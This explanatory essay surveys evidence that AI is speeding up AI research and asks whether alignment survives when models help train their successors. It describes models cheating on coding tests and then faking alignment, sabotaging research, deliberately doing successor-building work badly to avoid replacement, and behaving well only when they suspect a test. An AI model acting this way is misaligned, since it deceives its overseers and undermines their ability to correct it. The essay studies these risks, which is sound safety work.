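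METR found that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new pace to the old is 1.5 to 2.8.

The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Including them makes a lasting change in pace look more likely. Without them, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise kept to the old pace. Including them also explains why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the technical card for its model Haiku 5.5.

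Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. He thought this could be a fluke, and suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Anthropic's later models seem to have been above it, at least on the company's own index.

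The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The number of points between an easy benchmark and a hard one also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is spread out. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks gains more points if those tasks are assumed to lie far apart on the scale than if they are assumed to lie close together. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

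METR judges the pace to be "around twice" what it was, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and the team wasn't unanimous. Readers who have only the published benchmark analysis should probably be less confident than METR that the pace has doubled.

### Easily graded tasks and a slow start

METR acknowledges that the index covers mostly "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. A version of the Associated Press story on NewsBreak contrasts these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. AI companies can train their models directly on tasks they can grade, so the models may improve faster on those tasks than on others. METR therefore claims only that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and says it doesn't know how far this carries over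 to other work.

Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight than Epoch AI's to coding and long agentic tasks. That would make it a worse measure of general ability but perhaps a better one of progress towards automated research, which involves a lot of coding. He would therefore watch Anthropic's index more closely.

A slow baseline would also make the later pace look faster. Todd raised this possibility before METR's investigation. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so some of its gains could have come from catching up with methods other companies already used. METR lists the same problem among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

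*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration never happened, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR hasn't settled which is right, so the 1.4 estimate deserves more attention than it gets in headlines about a doubling.

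Progress early in METR's baseline period was fast, at least as measured by the length of tasks that Anthropic's models could do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. The length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and most of the second year came before the change that METR found.

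### How much of the extra speed comes from AI

Anthropic has been spending more and more on computing power, which improves models even without better ideas. Todd suspected that an unusually large training run might explain Mythos Preview, and that the company couldn't keep making such big increases. METR examined Anthropic's figures and is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Steady growth in compute adds about the same amount of progress every year, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before, which METR ruled out.

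The remaining possible causes include better methods, better staff and help from AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

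so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The other 0.18 comes from everything else. This treats the causes as adding up. If they multiply instead, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7.

The next table shows the same additive calculation for both ends of METR's range, and for a case in which AI caused only half of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | AI's part if it caused half | AI's part if it caused 80% |
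|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving during the baseline period, so they somewhat understate its total effect.

The evidence for the 80% figure is weaker than the evidence for the pace. METR presents it as a guess, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speedup to attribute to AI. One researcher gave a plausible account of how AI helps, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. How much this speeds up progress depends on how good the skipped ideas were.

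METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the view that a shortage of chips will soon hold research back. But METR changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't check whether METR missed anything.

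### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The median estimate for Opus 4.6 in February was two times, according to Todd, and the average for Mythos Preview was four.

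The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR considers it very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals isn't the same as speeding up the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

Even a completely accurate twelvefold figure could fit with a doubling overall. By Greenblatt's rough conversion, staff who work 12 times as fast would make overall progress

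2/3 × 12^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 2.9

times as fast. That is well above the 1.7 attributed to AI, although METR's range is wide enough to include it. But if the labour exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.55, which Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible, the result is about 1.7. In that case staff really could be 12 times as productive, and the wait for experiments and training runs would absorb most of the gain.

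The staff could also be overestimating. With the exponent at 0.55, they would need to be only about 3.8 times as productive to account for the 1.7. Todd had similar doubts about the earlier fourfold figure, since he thinks such surveys attract the heaviest AI users. He cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain in labour productivity is a factor of about 1.6, which would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic itself estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress.

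The polls can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. They are better evidence of a trend, because answers to the same kind of question became much higher within eight months. The trend is also uncertain, though, because the company asked about different models in different ways.

### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives one reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed that the tools made them faster.

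That result describes the tools of early 2025 and isn't good evidence about today's models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do some of their tasks without AI.

The trial underestimates the benefit of AI if the developers who gain most from it decline to take part. For example, if AI made half of all developers twice as fast and the other half 10% faster, but everyone in the first group refused to work without it, the trial would find a gain of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they had several AI agents working at once.

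Becker and colleagues therefore think the new data are an unreliable guide to the current effect and probably understate it. Later estimates, including METR's from coding-agent transcripts and Kwa's from the growth in Anthropic's merged code, suggest substantial speedups. These two rely on assumptions that a randomised trial wouldn't need. There is still no good trial of how much current models help experienced developers, let alone AI researchers, and running one will get harder as fewer people agree to work without AI.

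### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rose from below 1% to 26% in six months. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from this trend that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection extends far beyond a short run of data, and it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

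The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed, because a company could reach 80% by having AI write code that nobody would have written before. The company also reports both the code share and the index itself, and it has an interest in seeming ahead of its competitors. It also has some reason to report low figures, because a high figure brings it closer to its own safety threshold.

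Anthropic's August Risk Report shows why an outside check is useful. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it gave readers little idea of how close the speedup was to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

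OpenAI has had no comparable investigation of its research speed. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

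In the same month, Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, judged OpenAI's published results on real research tasks to be flat. If he is right, the company's models had improved on benchmarks without yet getting much better at its actual research. His assessment predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which in November did much better than earlier models at training a small language model, one of OpenAI's research tests. Because that test has a clear score, the result doesn't settle whether the model is also better at research that is harder to score.

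### Assistance without autonomy

Case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are a small outside check on that kind of research. AI agents handled the engineering in work on two papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and their authors may have judged the agents against their own approach. The failure still fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An agent that does the engineering well and is bad at deciding when to give up is of little use alone, but it can save a lot of time for a researcher who makes that decision. METR could therefore be right about a doubling even if agents still can't produce a good paper by themselves.

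It also means the doubling depends on people who still follow the work closely enough to direct it. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, and METR expects these to play a larger role soon. If they do, the company could gain speed while its staff make fewer of the decisions, and the benchmark index would measure the gain in speed but not the staff's smaller role.

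## Whether AI researchers would pass on alignment to the systems they train

As AI systems take on more of the training work, each model will depend more on the one before it. An aligned model would presumably try to align its successor, but it might fail, as human researchers sometimes do. A model can also influence its successor in ways nobody intends.

### How one model shapes the next

The most direct route for passing on alignment is training data. In distillation, a company trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Models also train on their own output, which the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes as routine, along with models rewriting the software that lets them act as agents.

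Reward design is another way AI researchers could pass on their alignment. During reinforcement learning, an AI or a program that an AI wrote often scores the student's attempts. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to answers that resemble its own, the student will learn to answer more like the grader.

An automated researcher also influences its successor by choosing experiments. If it never proposes testing how a new training method affects honesty, the company may adopt the method without knowing its effect. This omission is harder to detect than a faulty dataset or scoring program because it leaves nothing for people to inspect afterwards.

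Models help write and grade the tests that decide which system a company releases. Companies train many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best on them. If the tests miss a fault, this selection does nothing to remove it, and may favour it if it raises the score.

### Mistakes, accidents and sabotage

An automated researcher could pass on a fault through an honest mistake. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied what happens when examples of cheating get into distillation data. Their test environment distinguishes cheating from real success by checking separately whether a model's program passes the tests and whether its answer is mathematically correct. When as little as 1% of the training examples showed cheating, the student model learned to cheat. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse and spread it to other kinds of task. If 1% of a dataset showed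 cheating, a reviewer who read 100 random examples would have a roughly 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing none of it.

A trait can also pass to the student when the teacher isn't trying to influence anyone and every training example is correct, so more careful proofreading wouldn't prevent it.

The third possibility is that a model with a dangerous disposition deliberately shapes its successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. In controlled tests, some models have sabotaged research work. A saboteur would look for whatever the checks miss, so a check that catches nearly all honest mistakes might catch very little sabotage.

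### What could happen over ten generations

Suppose each generation of AI trains the next, and an aligned model has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor. If nobody ever repairs a misaligned model, the chance that alignment survives ten generations is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

Now suppose people find and repair half of the existing faults in each generation. If a is the share of model lines that are currently aligned, the share in the next generation is

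0.95 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a).

This levels off at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, where new faults and repairs balance. It reaches that level within about five generations and stays there afterward.

The last column of the table keeps the total fault rate at about 5% but assumes that one fault in five is of a kind that nobody ever detects.

| Generations | No repair | Half of faults repaired | Half repaired, but a fifth of new faults undetectable |
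|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 91% | 76% |
| 50 | 8% | 91% | 56% |

If some faults can't be detected, the share of systems with faults never levels off. These faults accumulate even if they arise in only 1% of generations, and repairing the other faults doesn't slow the accumulation.

The 91% also depends on the repair rate staying the same when the model is faulty. This would be reasonable if independent people did the repairs. But if the faulty model helps check its successor, or if the checker is another model with the same fault, the repair rate may be lower when the model is faulty. If it fell from 50% to 5%, the long-run aligned share would fall from 91% to 50%.

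The 91% includes model lines that went wrong and were later repaired. A line has a 40% chance of going wrong at least once in ten generations. The calculation assumes this is harmless as long as someone repairs the line later, which may not be true of a model that can resist repair.

If all of a company's models descend from one base model, they may share its faults. A 9% misalignment rate at any moment might then mean a 9% chance that all the models are misaligned, in which case no aligned model would be left to help fix them.

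The 95% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that research on how hidden traits pass between models covers a single round of training. Research over many generations mostly concerns "model collapse", the loss of quality when models keep training on other models' output.

### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

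A model with the goal of building an aligned successor would still need a way to check whether it had built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

In their setting, an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is acceptable. Its goal is to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. Since the agent can't predict everything the successor will do, it can't check each action in advance. It has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only when it has proved the action acceptable, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be acceptable.

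The agent can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements the axioms already prove. The agent therefore can't fully trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, calls this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms that it can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

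Today's AI companies don't prove that their models are safe, and nobody expects an automated researcher to work only from proofs. The theorem rules out one kind of certainty, but a developer with good evidence may not need it. Developers still have reason to want a general argument that a successor is safe, because if it is more capable than whoever trains it, nobody can list its future actions and approve them one by one.

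### Christiano's case for rough corrigibility

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more hopeful argument in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He calls a system corrigible if it helps its overseers stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control, which includes helping them make sure that later systems do the same. Because such a system would help its overseers find its flaws, Christiano described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out close enough will tend to become more corrigible over time, so developers wouldn't need to get everything right the first time.

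Suppose, for example, that each generation adds one unit of error, and people then remove half of the total with the AI's help. If the error starts at two units, it falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches one. But suppose the AI stops helping when the error is above three units, and people can't remove any without it. Then a system that starts with four units gets worse by one unit each generation. Christiano's argument is about the first kind of system. It doesn't establish how large the basin is or whether the first automated researchers will be inside it.

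Yudkowsky has long objected that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable system with goals, because accepting correction usually makes those goals harder to achieve. If he is right, a roughly corrigible system might become less corrigible as it gets more capable, instead of moving towards the centre of the basin.

Another objection is that a model could sincerely want to help but be wrong about what counts as help. It might learn to keep its overseers satisfied rather than informed, and the two look much the same until there is bad news. The model would then give them less help with this flaw than with most others.

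The argument also depends on the model's ability, because a corrigible model may try to make its successor corrigible but lack the skill to train it that way. Christiano would answer that people and the model can find the mistake together. That is reasonable for mistakes that show up in time, but some of those found in experiments since 2025 are hard to see.

### Preferences hidden in strings of numbers

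In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then train a student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction, and ask about its favourite animal.

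In one of the original tests, the teacher model had a preference for owls. The student model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Misalignment could pass to the student in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues saw this only when the teacher and student came from the same base model (or from nearly identical ones). They also had a mathematical explanation, which goes roughly as follows. Let Δ be the small change to the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by JΔ. If the student starts from the same base model and takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change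 is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers needn't point in that direction.

The effect could also be useful, because an aligned teacher might pass on good traits that nobody thought to put in the training data. But a company can't rely on this without knowing which traits will pass to the student.

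### How much depends on a shared base model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that subliminal learning did not transfer preferences between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Qwen named the tiger as its favourite animal 8.4% of the time before training on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and 2.6% of the time afterwards. When OLMo was trained on numbers from Qwen teachers, the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs.

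Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They trained thousands of students and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured their teacher's animal more than any control did, and the typical gain among those students.

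| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

For different architectures, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 4% of students above every control, so the effect is probably real but small. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language.

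Transfer was stronger when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of on finished text. With this training, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the explanation is that the training included the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply. But companies do train models on such probabilities, and removing every mention of the trait from the text wouldn't remove it from the probabilities.

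Nief and colleagues think the original effect is fragile. They studied student models trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. A student taught to like wolves named them 50.4% of the time when given the same standard instructions as in training, but only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer by training all the weights of a small model, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes too far, but it does seem to depend heavily on the details of training.

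Whether a successor inherits hidden traits depends mostly on whether it shares a base model with the system that trains it. Training the next model from new starting weights probably breaks most of this link. A company could avoid waiting months for a new training run by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, but that keeps the link intact. The fastest way to build successors may therefore also pass on hidden traits most easily.

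### Finding traits that nobody was looking for

Filtering the training text may not be enough to control what a student model inherits, according to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper focuses on another method, which penalises the student during training for moving too far from a reference model.

Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student can move in the direction associated with a particular trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But the method requires the developer to know which trait to look for, and a company's main worry is a trait it doesn't know about. Students also may not inherit exactly what the teacher has. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked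 up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's trait.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find the trait without knowing in advance what it is. They train students on several kinds of data from the same teacher and compare how the students' weights change. Skills for particular tasks vary between datasets, while the teacher's hidden trait should appear in all of them. The method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also identifies inherited traits from changes in the student's weights, without needing the training data.

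If these methods work on more than animal preferences, they would make some undetectable faults detectable, which would make the 91% calculation more realistic. A complicated disposition, such as one that appears only when a model has a chance to gain power, may be much harder to recognise in the weights than a preference for owls.

### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

Subliminal learning starts with a teacher that already has the trait, but in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed how misalignment could arise from a flaw in the training tasks. They told a model about some ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make the program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass.

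The model learned to cheat, and it also started to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated nearly every time. The researchers call this "inoculation prompting". It probably works because a model that cheats against the rules learns that it is a system that breaks rules, while a model that is allowed to cheat learns only to cheat on these tests.

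Anthropic's experiment is some of the best evidence that an ordinary mistake can create a dangerous disposition. An automated researcher could write thousands of coding tasks for its successor, and some would probably have loopholes. The successor could then become misaligned even if the automated researcher wasn't. However, Anthropic's researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

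Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the result with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems to be wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. In runs where the model learned to cheat, misalignment rose at about the same time. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to roughly the level of models that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setting.

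Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards, the model approved of cheating when asked and defended that view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this training. On the study's misalignment scale from 0 to 1, models with the training scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

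The prepared model gave the answers its trainers wanted, but those answers were a poor predictor of how further training would change it. This matters for a chain of successors because each model may go through more training after its developer has checked it.

### Repairs that only hide the fault

A developer that finds its model is misaligned might train it on good examples until it passes the tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this can leave the model misaligned and make the misalignment harder to detect.

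In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was computer code with hidden security flaws, and the rest was helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers like code. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't fully remove the misalignment either. After inoculation prompting, particular cues still triggered some misalignment, though less when the model was trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

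Dubiński and colleagues still think these repairs may be worth making because they reduce misbehaviour overall, but a developer could mistake a hidden fault for a fixed one. In the earlier calculation, 5% of generations develop a fault and people repair half of the faults. If half of those repairs only hid the problem, about 75% of model lines would be aligned after ten generations instead of 91%, and the share would keep falling while the company still recorded a steady 91%.

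### Would a misaligned AI hesitate?

The law professor Peter Salib thinks that misaligned AI systems would have their own reasons to avoid building successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the usual argument for why people should fear a more capable AI and applies it to the AI itself. If alignment is hard, an AI that builds a smarter one can't be sure that it will share its goals. (Salib says that words like "fear" can be metaphors here. His argument only requires the AI to act as if it had reasons.)

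His example is an AI that is rewarded for each paper clip it makes itself. If it builds a better AI and gives it the same kind of reward, the new AI gets no credit for the old one's paper clips, so the two compete for steel.

Giving both AIs the same reward wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied reward in training. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. It kept collecting keys even when it later had more than it could use, apparently because it had learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, the first paper clip AI might value bending metal, while its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor made more paper clips.

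Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest. He therefore expects a typical AI to understand the danger before it can align a successor, and to stop improving itself. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

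Salib argues that if AI systems learned early how to align their successors, this would probably mean alignment is easier than he assumes, so people should be able to solve it too. He is responding to the objection that this early success might be more dangerous, because the systems could then improve themselves without the risk of creating misaligned successors.

One common reply is that some improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals, such as getting faster chips, using better tools, or making copies that delete themselves after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but expects that getting it would take a lot of work in the physical world, such as building a chip factory, which people might notice. He thinks copies could become competitors if each one cared about its own achievements.

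*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that this is a reason to want improvement, but argues that the risk of creating a rival can outweigh it.

A more serious problem for Salib's argument is that AI companies, not their models, decide whether to build successors. If a model refused to help, the company could retrain it or use another one. Over time it would tend to keep the models that do the work willingly, including any that don't care what their successors value. His argument therefore seems to apply best to an AI that has already escaped human control and can decide for itself whether to build a successor.

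Subliminal learning also casts some doubt on Salib's claim that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people. A model can pass a preference to a student from the same base model just by producing data, without understanding how. People can't do this, because they can't train a model from a copy of their own brain. So an AI might be able to give a successor its own goals before people know how to give it the goals they want it to have, which would be bad by Salib's own reasoning. So far the evidence mostly concerns simple preferences, and the effect is much weaker between different base models, so an AI with something important to lose might still not rely on it.

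If Salib is right about the motive, a misaligned model that didn't want a successor might accept the work and do it badly instead of refusing. It would have reason to do this if it expected its developer to replace it for objecting. The company could mistake the poor results for a sign that the research problem was harder than expected.

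## Whether safety tests of current models apply to the first automated researchers

When a company decides whether to let an AI model run its research, most of its evidence about how the model will behave comes from tests of that model and earlier ones. It has to infer from good behavior in those tests that the first systems to automate AI research will also behave well. Developers make a similar inference before every release, but automating AI research differs from most tests in at least six ways.

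| | In most tests today | In automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A model much like ones people have already studied | A more capable model, which may see options its predecessors missed |
| Length of task | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Copies | One or a few | Thousands, which may communicate |
| Access | Mock files and simulated tools | The code, data and tests that produce the next model |
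| Human review | Researchers study the results | People read a small share of the work |
| Stakes | Nothing of lasting use to the model | A real chance to shape successors or escape correction |

The number of copies matters because behaviour that is rare in each run can be frequent across many runs. If a model completes 1,800 independent test runs without a serious violation, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on its violation rate at about 3/1,800, or one in 600. With 10,000 agents each doing three runs a day, that test result is still consistent with 30,000/600 = 50 violations a day. This calculation assumes that real runs resemble the test runs, which the other rows of the table give reasons to doubt.

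A company can make its tests longer and use more agents, but it can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the company's computers to see whether the model declines. The opportunity has to be fake, and the result is informative only if the model mistakes it for a real one.

### Reasons to expect similar behaviour

AI companies mostly improve their systems in steps, so the first automated researcher will probably resemble models that many people have studied, with similar training and many of the same faults. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the company's research. But a model that could do so may arrive soon. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI research,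 based on the progress it expects from future models.

Anthropic bases its safety argument on this resemblance. For each new model, it lists what has changed since the last one instead of starting again. For Mythos 5.2, it treated five of its eight main claims as unaffected. The model's greater ability had weakened the support for the other three, but Anthropic thought its conclusions still held.

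Mowshowitz likes the method and for now mostly agrees with the result, but he fears that Anthropic will dismiss each small change as unimportant and keep using the argument after it has stopped being credible. Because small changes can add up to a large one, a company could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the one for which it first made the argument.

Internal use may be the best reason to expect test results to carry over, because the work is close to what an automated researcher would do. Many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model for technical work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also ran an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to Financial Express' *AI can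 explain how it ‘thinks’*. If models tended to cut corners on research code, a company would probably see many small examples before it handed over the whole process.

However, this experience comes from a period when people still review much of the work and make the important decisions, so it can't show how a model behaves once they stop.

### A method that has to work the first time

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest argument against relying on tests. They argue that engineers can study their mistakes and try again until an AI system is able to take over, but after that a serious mistake may leave nobody able to correct it. All the testing happens before that point, so a safety method has to work the first time it is used on a system that could take over. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test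 on the ground for years but can't reach for repairs after launch.

This argument applies even to a model that isn't pretending to behave well. A model that can't take control may behave well only because taking control is never an available way to achieve its goals. Its good behaviour in tests would be real, but it would be a poor guide to the behaviour of a more capable successor that could see a way to take control.

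How worrying this is depends on how much the faults of models below the threshold differ from those of models above it. If the dangerous faults already appear in weaker forms in today's models, then years of finding and fixing them are good practice. If they depend on abilities that today's models lack, the practice covers the wrong faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's methods might not remain sufficient, because "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

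The first automated researchers might be able to do all of a laboratory's research but unable to defeat their containment, in which case the company could continue testing them. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument therefore applies more directly to the successors that these systems build. But if research then ran at ten times its old pace, the successors might arrive only a few months later, and the automated researchers would be doing much of the testing.

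### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*).

A year later, the problem had grown at both leading companies. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, thezvi reports.

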